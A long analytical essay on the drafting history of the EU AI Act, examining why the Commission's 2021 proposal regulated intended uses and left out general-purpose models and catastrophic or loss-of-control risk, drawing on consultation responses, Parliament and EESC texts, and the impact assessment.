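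An addition had to meet both of these conditions:

- Providers intend the systems for use in one of the eight areas already in Annex III.
- The systems pose a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights that is at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list.

With this power, the Commission could have added another kind of recruitment software. It could not have added the text model, because the provider did not intend it for any of the eight areas. It also could not have created a ninth area, such as software that assists with laboratory work on viruses. Adding "systems for cyberattacks" would have been pointless even if they had fit one of the areas, because criminals would ignore the requirement to get a CE marking.

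The risk condition was less of an obstacle. A disaster that kills thousands of people clearly harms health and safety, and Article 7(2) required the Commission to consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it was reversible. But the list of criteria began with the system's intended purpose. It also included how widely the system was used and whether it had already caused harm or raised "significant concerns", as shown by reports to national authorities. Officials could have acted on such concerns before an accident, but they would have needed documented reports, which are scarce for something that has never happened. The Commission's memorandum described Annex III as covering risks that had already materialised or were likely to do so "in the near future".

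Two other provisions allowed changes, but neither was a substitute. Article 4 let the Commission update the list of techniques that count as AI, but the text model already counted as AI. Article 84(7) required the Commission to propose amendments to the law if technology made them necessary. Those amendments would have needed the full legislative procedure with Parliament and the Council, which took more than three years for the AI Act.

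In its first changes to the proposal, drafted in November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) added digital infrastructure, pollution control and insurance to the high-risk uses, all within areas already on the list. A delegated act could perhaps have done much the same, but the Council had to write a new article for general purpose AI systems.

### The internal market and the military exclusion

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to. The European Commission based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, where goods and services move freely between member states. In the memorandum, the Commission argued that some governments were already considering national AI rules, and that differing national rules would split the market and leave companies unsure which ones applied to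 them.

A law based on intended use can still protect people, and the first recital of the Commission's proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, lists a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims. But the Commission attached the duties to the sale, supply and use of AI systems, so a company that was still training a model, and had neither supplied it nor put it to use, had no duties yet. Those duties would start too late to prevent people from losing control of a model during its development.

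The evidence suggests that Article 114 did not prevent the Commission from addressing catastrophic risk. The Commission included power grids because they posed a danger to life at large scale, and it did so on the same legal basis. Gstrein and colleagues note that Article 114 also remained the main basis of the adopted law, which does contain rules for general-purpose AI. To propose such rules in 2021, the Commission would have had to present them as common conditions for selling models in the EU. This would have been fairly easy to justify, because Article 114 is meant to solve problems like a company facing 27 different national safety tests for the same model.

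The law excluded military AI, and with it some of the most direct routes to mass death. Article 2(3) exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", which would include an autonomous weapon or a program that advises on launching missiles. The Commission worded the exemption somewhat more narrowly in Recital 12, limiting it to uses that fall entirely under the EU's common foreign and security policy, where national governments keep most of the power.

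The military exclusion hardly affects the text model because it applies only to systems that are "exclusively" military. The proposal still covers a model that a company sells to the public, even if an army is among the customers. A model that an army developed itself for cyber operations would be exempt, but the criminal who attacked the electricity company used a civilian product. The exclusion therefore can't explain why the proposal offered so little protection against that attack.

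### The case for regulating uses

In the memorandum, the European Commission argued that whether an AI system is high-risk depends on what it is used for and how, as well as on what it does. Most respondents to its consultation who commented on this approach agreed with it. The Commission also considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk, and rejected them.

Using the text model to write a birthday poem harms nobody, but using it to rank job applicants can keep someone from getting a job. Testing it for fairness in recruitment before anyone may use it to write a poem would waste effort. A rule about recruitment software requires tests for the use that can cause harm, and makes the firm that knows the customers responsible for them.

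The argument is weaker for faults that come with the model. If the model has learned from web text to rate women lower, the same fault may turn up in a CV screener, a credit scorer and an essay grader, and each downstream developer has to discover it separately. The argument is weakest for the cyberattack, because a rule for the person who chooses the use does little good if that person is a criminal. Boine and Rolnick call it a misconception that an AI system's capacity for harm depends only on whether someone deploys it in a high-stakes setting. The criminal's emails support their view, since writing emails is a low-stakes use.

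The Commission also wanted to keep costs in proportion to the risk. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The maker of a spam filter or a video game would have paid almost nothing, which is an advantage over a law that treats all AI alike.

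In the worked example, though, the firm in Ghent bears these costs and the American company, which knows most about the model, bears none. If 200 firms build screeners on the same model and each spends €6,000 on compliance, they spend €1.2 million in total, partly to answer the same questions about the training data. The American company could answer those questions once. The firms would still need to run their own tests with real applications, so duties for the company would not replace theirs. Concern about cost is a reason to spare harmless products, but it does not follow that a company whose model is used in 200 high-risk products should have no duties.

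The best argument for regulating uses is probably that such a law is not tied to one technique. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Boine and Rolnick describe it as mainly a statistical regression with five or six variables, and note that the news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants in 2016. A law on large, advanced models would not have covered COMPAS, while Annex III included programs for this task. A law on models also needs a test for which models it covers. If the Commission had set the threshold at the size of GPT-3 in 2021, a developer could have stayed below it, or built a smaller model that worked better.

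The firm with the CV screener has the same duties whether it uses a regression or a text model, so for that product the law is fully neutral between techniques. Boine and Rolnick nevertheless argue that the Commission's law was not technology-agnostic, because it was built around end uses. They have a point about the duties, but not about the definition of AI, which was broad enough to cover almost anything. Duties tied to a purpose are neutral between techniques only as long as every technique leads to a product with a purpose, and by June 2020 that was no longer true.

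A law that regulates uses can also give duties to the supplier of a component. European standards for geotextiles used in dams apply to the manufacturer of the fabric, who may never see the dam. The manufacturer can meet them because someone has decided before the sale that the fabric is for a dam.

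## Who asked the EU to cover general systems or large-scale risk before 2022?

Some politicians, advisers and researchers asked the EU for wider coverage years before the 2021 proposal, but they rarely asked for the same thing. Their requests concerned general-purpose models, harm to society as a whole, or loss of control. Parliament and the EU's Economic and Social Committee raised loss of control in 2016 and 2017, before the Commission had an AI strategy. Harm to society came up repeatedly from then on. The clearest requests for rules on general-purpose models came in the summer of 2021, after the Commission had published its proposal.

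### Parliament's robotics resolution

In January 2015, Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and AI raised. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted its text, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare for this, it could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability to ensure "the survival of the species". Delvaux described the danger more bluntly than the expert group did two and a half years later.

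The committee cut most of this sentence. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term", where the earlier wording had said a few decades. The committee also removed the consequences, so the text no longer explained why this possibility might be a concern. Parliament adopted the shortened wording on 16 February as recital P of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

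However, the same committee strengthened the requests to the Commission. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes". The committee replaced this with a request for research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of robotics and AI, and wanted safety evaluations before new products reached the market. It also added a paragraph calling it essential to guarantee "that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The members who removed the warning were therefore not necessarily indifferent to the problem. Some may have thought that human survival did not belong in a text about liability for damage caused by robots.

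The resolution was mainly about liability, and Parliament wrote that it was appropriate "to start with civil liability issues". Parliament cannot propose laws itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to ask the Commission to propose one. Parliament attached no test, deadline or responsible authority to its demand for human control. A Commission official could reasonably have thought that a stop button and a trained operator would satisfy that demand.

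Parliament did not ask for rules on general-purpose models, which hardly existed in 2017. Its definition of a smart robot would have excluded them, because it required "at least a minor physical support", and a program that answers questions through a web page has no body of its own. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with technical experts who would monitor developments across sectors. Such an agency might well have noticed GPT-3 sooner than the officials who were writing a law about uses of AI.

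The European Parliament raised harm to society in two recitals, which mentioned AI's "direct and indirect effects on society as a whole" and the danger that wealth and influence would end up with a minority. The recitals gave these as reasons for acting, but neither described a duty that would prevent such harm.

### The Economic and Social Committee

The European Economic and Social Committee advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. On 31 May 2017, it adopted an opinion on AI by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion's title in the Official Journal's Polish edition is *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the workers' group, drafted the opinion and later joined the Commission's expert group.

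The Committee listed superintelligence among the areas where AI raised concerns for society, along with privacy, jobs and warfare. It reported Stephen Hawking's view that general AI would mean the end of humanity because it would keep developing at a pace people could not match. It also reported that some experts wanted a "kill switch" for systems that got out of control. The Committee itself demanded that people always be able to keep control of machines.

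The European Economic and Social Committee added that the debate about superintelligence was important but at that moment overshadowed the debate about the effects of existing AI. Both the warning and this reservation were already in *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the version that the responsible section approved on 4 May. Unlike Delvaux's recital, they reached the final vote intact.

The reservation assumes that public attention is limited, so time spent on Hawking's warnings is taken from problems such as biased mortgage software. This argument had some force in 2017, when no EU law dealt specifically with either, but much less by 2021. The Commission had by then drafted dozens of legal articles on existing uses, and a few more on advanced models would not have displaced them.

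The Committee's most practical request was to monitor "game-changers". These could be technical, such as a striking advance in AI's abilities that might signal the approach of general AI, or social, such as system failures or heavy job losses with no replacement jobs in sight. It wanted policymakers, companies, scientists and civil society to keep a joint list and respond in time, with legislation if necessary. GPT-3 would have been a strong candidate for such a list in June 2020. If it had been listed, someone would have had to ask whether a law under preparation still fitted the technology, even though the listing would not have proved that general AI was near.

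The European Economic and Social Committee's slogan, "human-in-command", was broad enough to cover everyday decisions about using AI, so people could support it without believing in superintelligence. In the press release on the Committee's opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller explained that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". A hospital that chooses not to buy a diagnostic program is in command in this sense. The expert group used the phrase in a similar way in its 2019 guidelines.

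The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion was more specific about harm to society. The Committee worried that algorithms could predict voters' preferences and steer their behaviour, which would threaten democracy. It wanted standards for transparency and control partly for this reason. It also called AI a "general purpose technology", but it used the term as economists do, for a technology that affects nearly every sector at once, like electricity, and not for a single model that can do many tasks.

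### "Should we fear artificial intelligence?"

Parliament returned to the subject in October 2017 with a workshop in Brussels. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on why human life keeps improving (Boucher, 2018, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*). The computer scientist Peter Bentley, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Häggström and Metzinger then discussed whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service published their papers in March 2018 as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*

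María Teresa Giménez Barbat, the Spanish member of Parliament who had requested the event, wrote the foreword. She considered it essential not to legislate on problems that do not exist. She named the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on humanity as one of the exaggerated fears, and cited Bentley, who called the existential threat from AI a myth. His full argument is in the collection's Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

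Bentley argued that intelligence develops only under pressure. He said a program that reads number plates will never learn anything else, even if it can modify itself, because nothing forces it to. An AI would therefore become only as intelligent as its makers pushed it to be, and could not run away from them. He also argued that every new kind of problem needs its own structure, so more computing power alone would not make a system cleverer than people. He described real AI as hundreds of kinds of highly specialised software, which could no more turn malicious than a spring or a gear could.

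These are serious arguments from someone who built such systems, and they described the AI of 2017 fairly well, but they don't show that loss of control is impossible. Companies might apply the pressure that Bentley thought necessary, because more capable systems sell better. GPT-3 also weakened his claim about structure. Two years after the collection appeared, it handled many kinds of problem with a single design, though it was neither superintelligent nor malicious.

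Metzinger drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, a later and much expanded version of his chapter, he asks for binding worldwide safety standards for AI research. He argues that if only some countries had such standards, research would move to the others, much as companies move profits to tax havens. He also wants the EU to set aside money for "unknown unknowns" and to ban research that risks creating conscious machines. He writes that political institutions typically dismiss risks of this kind as "mere science fiction".

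Research standards, unlike the 2021 proposal, would have applied to a company while it was still training a model, so Metzinger's request was quite relevant to loss of control during development. It was also very ambitious. In the later version, he concedes that it would not be "intellectually honest" to assume that most of his goals could be achieved in any realistic time frame.

The collection included both positions, but a member of Parliament who read only the foreword would probably have concluded that the danger was imaginary. Parliament's researchers leaned towards the foreword's view the following year. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted self-replicating robots, "a speculated and unlikely future", with tools for the early diagnosis of cancer, which already existed. Boucher thought all kinds of AI were worth discussing, but the contrast left out everything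 in between, including general-purpose models.

### Research centres and the White Paper

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge studies threats that could end human civilisation. In its published summary, *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the centre recommended learning from the cybersecurity community, trying different degrees of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy solutions. This emphasis is more practical than a defence of the expert group's passage on self-improving AI, which the centre might have seemed the most likely to offer of all the organisations that wrote to the Commission.

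These headings come from a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, to which Cambridge researchers had contributed. The heading on openness bears most directly on general-purpose models. A developer can publish a model for anyone to download, or keep it, sell access through an interface and refuse suspicious customers. The developer makes this choice before anyone has chosen a use for the model. OpenAI had made the choice a public issue twelve days before the response appeared, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. The response suggested that developers explore ways of releasing models, which falls far short of asking for a legal duty to test them.

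The White Paper of February 2020 gave such groups a better opportunity, because the Commission was now asking what a law should contain. *Consultation on the White Paper on AI*, a response by Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and other researchers from Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, concentrated on mandatory checks of high-risk applications by independent testing centres. This was stricter than the 2021 proposal, which would have let the firm in Ghent check its own CV screener. But the checks would not have covered a text model that was not on the high-risk list.

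Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI responded to the Commission in *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2020). The centre belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Nick Bostrom, had written the best-known book on superintelligence. In its summary, the centre presented its proposals as a way to reduce risks "to the safety and rights of Europeans", which was also how the Commission described the problem. It added that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that the European AI industry needed.

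The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was the most openly political of these groups. Its page on its European work, *European Union*, lists comments on the White Paper and an open letter signed by leading AI experts. The letter's title was a call for foresight in AI regulation. A law written in 2020 needed foresight to cover the models of 2023, but any official could agree with that general call without changing the law's text.

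A research centre has good reasons to write this way. An official drafting a rule on testing will find a paragraph about testing centres far more useful than one about extinction. The research centres had also seen what happened to the expert group's warning a year earlier. But writing this way made their expertise on catastrophe harder for the Commission to see. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh came closer to the problem of general-purpose models in April 2020, when they warned about drifting applications.

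### What the other respondents wrote about

The research centres were a tiny minority in the consultation, and the form that most contributors filled in led them towards other topics. The Open Society European Policy Institute's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces part of the form. Respondents rated the Commission's own ideas, such as support for a "lighthouse research centre", from 1 to 5. The form listed six concerns about AI: danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable decisions, difficulty in obtaining compensation, and inaccuracy. Anyone worried about loss of control had to write it in a short box for other concerns.

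Around nine in ten respondents rated breaches of fundamental rights as important, and nearly as many said the same of discrimination. The Commission did not offer "loss of control" as an option, so we don't know how many respondents would have ticked it, and the results are weak evidence that the public did not care about it.

The separate papers that organisations sent in give a better idea of what they chose to raise themselves. Global Partners Digital's *The European Commission’s White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) stressed the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. By contrast, the *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* (2020) from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the Commission had embraced the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before they have full proof of harm, and that its measures would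 slow innovation. A regulator under this kind of pressure would have found it hard to defend a rule against a disaster that had never happened.

Harm to society had more support. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, told the Commission in June 2020 that AI could change the distribution of wealth and power, as well as endanger safety and rights. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI drew attention to "second and third order effects" in its *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). A second-order effect of automated news feeds, for example, might be that citizens no longer agree on basic facts. The Commission therefore heard about harm to society from several sides before it wrote the proposal, though often in terms too general to turn easily into an article of law.

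The researchers had access to EU officials. The Cambridge group presented its work in 2020 at an assembly of the AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for people interested in AI policy, and reported many useful discussions with officials. The Future of Life Institute had advised on the expert group's assessment list, a questionnaire companies could use to check themselves against the guidelines. If the researchers had made a wider law their main demand, officials would at least have listened.

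### After April 2021

Once the Commission had published its proposal, critics could point to specific provisions missing from the text. About 300 organisations and individuals sent comments by the deadline of 6 August 2021.

The Future of Life Institute made the most direct request. It asked the Commission to deal with AI systems that have many possible uses, and to make providers consider effects on society as well as on individuals. Its example was a marketing system that influences how people vote. The harm to each voter may be negligible, but shifting 2% of the votes in a close election can change who governs the country.

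Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its partners also became more specific in their feedback on the proposal, recommending that the requirements for high-risk systems include an evaluation of "broader societal harms". Otherwise, a provider could test a system for errors and bias without considering the effects of a whole country using it. However, the evaluation would apply only to systems that already counted as high-risk.

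Smuha worked out the theory behind such requests in *Beyond the Individual*, an article published in September 2021. She distinguished individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose the police use a face-recognition program that often misidentifies people with dark skin. A man they wrongly arrest because of a false match suffers individual harm. People with dark skin suffer collective harm, because the program puts all of them at greater risk. Societal harm is damage to an interest everyone shares, in this case equality before the law, so it also affects people whom the program always identifies correctly.

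Smuha explained why a law that relies on victims to complain deals badly with societal harm. People may not know that a system has affected them. If they do know, their own loss may be too small for a court to consider, as in the election example, where no single voter has much of a case. Those who can sue will pursue their own interest, and their suit may end with a payment to them while the system stays in use.

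She took her remedies from environmental law, where citizens can often challenge a polluting factory without proving that it harmed them personally. For AI, she proposed mandatory impact assessments with public comment, independent monitoring of effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to courts that do not depend on individual harm. The Commission's proposal gave citizens none of these rights, nor a right to complain to the authority in charge.

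Smuha identified a gap in how the EU thought about harm, but she was not writing about catastrophe. Her examples concerned equality, democracy and the rule of law, which usually erode slowly and which a simple program can damage as easily as an advanced one. Her mechanisms could still help against larger dangers. A model that might help someone attack a power grid has no victims until the attack, so a law that relies on complaints will miss it too.

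*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* made the fullest case for treating the models themselves as a source of risk. More than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote the report, which introduced the term "foundation models". They warned that when many products depend on a few models, every product inherits the same faults. They also discussed misuse, effects on society and possible catastrophic risks from future models, including systems that pursue badly specified goals. The report covered all three subjects missing from the Commission's proposal.

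Stanford researchers published "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" on 16 August 2021, ten days after the Commission had stopped taking comments on the AI Act. They had not written it for the EU, and it did not propose amendments to the Act. Governments in the Council were still working on their version, and their draft of that November contained a new article on general purpose AI systems.

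## Why were general-purpose models and catastrophic risk left out?

Five explanations are plausible. The technology may have been too new, or a few well-known scandals may have given officials too narrow an idea of AI. Officials may also have reused the kinds of law they knew. Many experts thought catastrophic risk was far-fetched, and companies had reasons to want a narrower law. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each would have left different evidence.

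| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Timing | Officials settled the design before they could have known about models like GPT-3, and lawmakers acted once they did know |
| Salient cases | The Commission's examples of harm come mostly from biased scores and face recognition |
| Legal habit | Officials describe the dangers of AI as gaps in existing law, and keep the White Paper's design when circumstances change |
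| Disrepute | Officials ignore catastrophe and loss of control or call them speculative, but treat general-purpose models like any other existing technology |
| Industry influence | Companies ask for these omissions before April 2021 |

The best evidence is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, because officials had to explain which problems they wanted to solve. The six they named did not include loss of control or catastrophe. They were dangers to safety, violations of fundamental rights, authorities without enough power, legal uncertainty for companies, public mistrust, and differing national rules.

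### Was the technology too new?

The proposal came ten months after GPT-3's release in June 2020, but most of the analysis behind it had to be drafted sooner. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) shows that officials submitted their draft impact assessment on 18 November 2020, about five months after the release. To address GPT-3 in that draft, they would have had to notice it, realise that it did not fit a law built on intended purpose, collect evidence of harm and agree on a remedy. That was a lot to do in five months, especially as the model had hardly had time to harm anyone.

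The Board's rejection of the draft gave officials a second chance, and a very good one, to propose duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The Board asked for a more complete set of options, including alternatives to the list of high-risk systems and to the obligations. It also asked how officials could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, keep changing and behave unpredictably. The officials submitted a new version on 23 February 2021, ten weeks after the Board's meeting, and the Board's main remaining criticism was about the cost estimates. The Board did not mention general-purpose models or catastrophe in either opinion, so it overlooked the gap too.

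The officials did know that models were growing. In a passage on differing national rules, the European Commission mentioned that "advanced models work with billions of parameters" and concluded that companies must be able to scale up across the whole EU to remain competitive. The officials treated the size of the models as a reason to unify the market and did not ask what such models could do. In a footnote, they wrote that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning that they follow instructions written by a programmer. This may well have been true of the software in use. The officials cited a survey in which only 10% of European companies used AI to process language. But the law would not apply before 2023 at the earliest, so current use was a poor guide to the systems it would have to cover.

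The officials also had to forecast how the problems would develop without a new law. They expected the same problems to affect more people as AI spread to more situations and sectors. They did not consider that the systems might become more capable. This omission is the best evidence that timing was only part of the reason, because officials could have asked what AI might be able to do in five years without having heard of GPT-3. The Economic and Social Committee had already asked in 2017 for advances in AI capabilities to be monitored.

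People who worked on the AI Act have since emphasised timing. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered it through Parliament, told Euronews (2023) that foundation models became a significant factor only after the Commission had published its proposal. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview that Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter inside the Commission, gave to the Zurich newspaper NZZ. According to this summary, Mazzini blamed part of the law's problems on the arrival of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT a week before the Council was due to finish its draft, which led to "enormous time pressure" and talk of "apocalyptic scenarios".

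Both men were explaining what happened in 2022 and 2023, which is not quite the same as explaining the Commission's omissions in 2021. Tudorache is right if "significant" means commercially important. Mazzini does not seem to regard the original text as too narrow. In an interview in Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he criticises the final law for going further than necessary in places. Drafters also have an interest in describing a gap as unforeseeable.

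The Council's behaviour is harder to reconcile with their account. It added its article on general purpose AI in November 2021, within seven months of seeing the proposal and a year before ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick report that academics and interest groups had pointed out the problem when the Council's debates began. The main change in those seven months was that outsiders could read the text and criticise it. Timing fully explains why the White Paper of February 2020 did not deal with GPT-3, but it only partly excuses the proposal's omission of general-purpose models.

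### Biased scores and the idea of AI as statistics

Boine and Rolnick argue that policymakers had learned to think of AI as faulty statistics. Until the late 2010s, they write, people commonly imagined AI as an agent, a machine that makes and carries out plans, such as a domestic robot or a chess computer. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,896 experts in 2014, it asked about robots, self-driving cars and "intelligent digital agents". The Commission still thought of AI this way in April 2018, when it defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions "with some degree of autonomy".

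Two scandals then drew attention to much simpler programs. One involved COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Boine and Rolnick explain its method with the example of a teacher who plots the heights and weights of 20 students, draws the line that fits best, and uses it to guess a 21st student's weight from their height. COMPAS worked similarly, but with more people, more variables and a curve instead of a line. A probation officer entered facts such as the defendant's age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests, and received a score. At most, the score estimated how many out of 100 people with a similar record would reoffend, but some judges treated it as a scientific prediction about the individual defendant.

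The other scandal, in 2018, involved Cambridge Analytica, a company that used Facebook data to influence elections. It calculated how strongly people's "likes" correlated with traits such as neuroticism, then designed different messages for different personalities. Neither this company nor the maker of COMPAS called its software AI, but journalists and policymakers increasingly did.

To stop people from blindly trusting scores like those from COMPAS, experts explained that algorithms are neither intelligent nor autonomous, and that humans are behind them. That was sensible for COMPAS, but Boine and Rolnick believe it also changed the legal definition of AI. The 2021 proposal defined AI as "software" that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives" and no longer mentioned autonomy.

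In their view, this idea of AI led to three misconceptions about harm:

- A system can cause harm only if someone uses it in a high-stakes setting.
- The harm affects only individuals.
- The harm comes from the data, so better data will make the system safe.

A model can be dangerous even if its data is perfect, because the danger can come from what the model is able to do. Researchers showed this by changing a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It found 40,000 potential chemical weapons. This result became public in 2022, so the Commission's officials could not have learned from it before then.

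Boine and Rolnick cite the White Paper as evidence that the scandals influenced the Commission. Its few concrete examples of harm include bias in predicting reoffending and racial bias in face recognition, which the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had demonstrated. Boine and Rolnick also classified the 21 high-risk uses in Annex III. They judged that 18 help someone decide whether a person gets a service or can exercise a right. For the other three, including safety components in critical infrastructure, they answered "it depends".

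Their remaining evidence is weaker. They found 2,190 results in a Google Scholar search for texts from 2017 to 2020 containing "COMPAS", "propublica" and "bias". They give no similar count for other dangers, so this figure cannot show that bias displaced them as a concern. It also cannot show that officials read the texts.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission gave several pages of examples of AI systems that put people's rights at risk, such as an Amsterdam program that used postal codes to estimate which children might commit crimes, and systems that recognised the gender of white men well but not that of black women. It also wrote that a violation of rights "is not a flaw of the technology per se" but the responsibility of the people who design and use it. Critics of COMPAS had been telling the public nearly the same thing.

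But officials held weaker versions of the three misconceptions than Boine and Rolnick describe. They wrote that mass surveillance affects society as a whole. The safety risks they listed included stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and an industrial robot that hurts someone because its designers told it to maximise the work rate and did not foresee the situation. Better data alone would not prevent either accident. The robot is a small case of loss of control, since it pursues the goal its makers gave it in a way they did not want. The officials cited a standard textbook for these risks, co-written by Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control on a much larger scale.

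The change in the definition is also weaker evidence than it looks. The officials quoted an OECD definition from 2019 that already contained the phrase "human-defined objectives", along with "varying levels of autonomy". They also used the OECD's term "intelligent agent", so they had not abandoned the older idea of AI. In the proposal they dropped autonomy but added "content" to the OECD's list of outputs (predictions, recommendations and decisions). They may have been thinking of fake images and video, for which they proposed a labelling rule. In a later paper that Mazzini co-wrote, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues argue that a definition that includes "content" already covers generative AI.

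The scandals therefore explain fairly well which harms officials addressed with detailed duties. Officials knew of other harms, including some unrelated to statistics, but did much less about them.

### Existing law and the White Paper's head start

The officials first described existing EU rules on fundamental rights, product safety, liability and services, then looked for gaps in how those rules applied to AI. Much stand-alone software, for example, fell outside product-safety law. The required checks also assumed that a product stays the same after sale, which is not true of a system that continues to learn.

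This method is good at finding gaps in existing law, but it easily misses a danger that no law has dealt with before. The EU had directives on discrimination and on unsafe machinery, so officials could ask whether those laws still worked when an employer or a factory used AI. It had no directive on keeping control of a highly capable AI system, so officials had no existing law to check for gaps.

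General-purpose models also fit poorly into product-safety law. The European Commission wrote that this law "focuses on the safety of the final product as a whole", and rules for more than 20 sectors, from toys to medical devices, followed the same pattern. A general-purpose model is closer to a raw material than a final product. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares these models to "mouldable digital plasticine" and argues that the product-safety approach cannot be applied to them.

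A thing's purpose also determines its legal treatment in areas well outside product safety. Boine and Rolnick describe a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony after six months because the animal was two centimetres too tall. The extra height would not have mattered to most buyers, but the seller had sold the pony for competitions with a height limit. EU data protection law likewise allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes. A lawyer trained in these fields would probably have started with intended purpose without thinking of it as a choice.

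Boine and Rolnick describe what happened after the White Paper as path dependence. They take the term from the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who uses it for outcomes "shaped in specific and systematic ways by the historical path leading to it". In countries such as the United States, law is path dependent partly because courts must follow earlier judgments. Nothing obliged the Commission to follow its own White Paper, so the pressure to do so must have come from elsewhere.

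Politics explains much of the omission. Smuha notes that Ursula von der Leyen promised, before becoming Commission president, to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The White Paper appeared within that period, and a public consultation then sought views on its high-risk approach. On 9 June 2020 the governments in the Council called for a "risk-based, proportionate" approach. In early October, about four months after GPT-3's release, the heads of government asked the Commission to determine clearly which AI applications should count as high-risk. If officials had returned in November with a plan to regulate models instead, they would have been proposing something nobody had asked them for.

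By the time of the impact assessment, the officials were choosing between a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk applications (with or without codes of conduct for the rest), and binding requirements for all applications. These options differed in how many applications the law would cover and how strictly, but in all of them the application remained the thing to regulate.

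The officials could evidently still change the design when they heard a clear objection. They dropped the part of the White Paper's test that singled out sectors after Metzinger, Coeckelbergh and others criticised it. But before the summer of 2021 they had heard almost no objections about general-purpose models, and without them the existing design survived.

### The reputation of long-term risk

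The dispute in the expert group is direct evidence that many specialists considered artificial general intelligence too speculative for an official text. Smuha conveys the mood in 2019, describing AI ethics as a field that had until recently belonged to "sci-fi loving philosophers". She also expected AI to change society slowly and subtly, less theatrically than in films. She was not mocking anyone, and she took the group's disagreement seriously. But an official who shared her expectations would have looked for gradual harm to rights and habits and spent little time on sudden disasters.

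It is harder to show that this attitude decided what went into the proposal. In the impact assessment, the officials did not list loss of control as a danger they had considered and found too unlikely. They discussed smaller versions of it, such as the industrial robot, and mentioned that a developer or operator might misuse AI to "disable human agency, control and intermediation". Elsewhere they wrote that AI, combined with robotics and connected devices, was acquiring the potential for tasks "far beyond human capacity". A reader worried about loss of control would have seen a warning in that sentence, but the officials were describing the benefits of AI and gave the exploration of space and the ocean floor as examples.

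The officials may have rejected catastrophic risk as science fiction, or they may never have thought that it belonged in a law. The documents fit both possibilities. If Silicon Continent reports Mazzini's words correctly, the phrase "apocalyptic scenarios" suggests that he did not think the 2021 proposal should have covered them.

The disrepute of ideas about superintelligence is a poor explanation for why general-purpose models were left out. GPT-3 was a product, and people could see that it could do ordinary harm without believing in superintelligence. The term "general purpose AI" may have caused some confusion. Boine and Rolnick point out that computer scientists such as Russell had used it to mean artificial general intelligence, so an official could have mistaken a request for rules on general-purpose AI for a request for rules on artificial general intelligence. This is a guess, and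 such requests were in any case rare before the proposal.

### What companies asked for

The evidence of industry influence in the expert group concerns the red lines, not the warning about artificial general intelligence. When the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in Tagesspiegel Background, "Has the arms industry successfully intervened in the process?" They pointed out that the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a ban. But they offered no evidence of lobbying, and the limits of the EU's powers over defence are a simpler explanation for the omission.

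The evidence of lobbying on general-purpose models is much better, but it comes from a later period. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes an "intense push" by large technology companies while the Council was working on its version. The companies wanted the firms that use their models to be responsible for complying with the law. The Council eventually left the hard questions for the Commission to settle. Parliament had the same debate from the summer of 2022.

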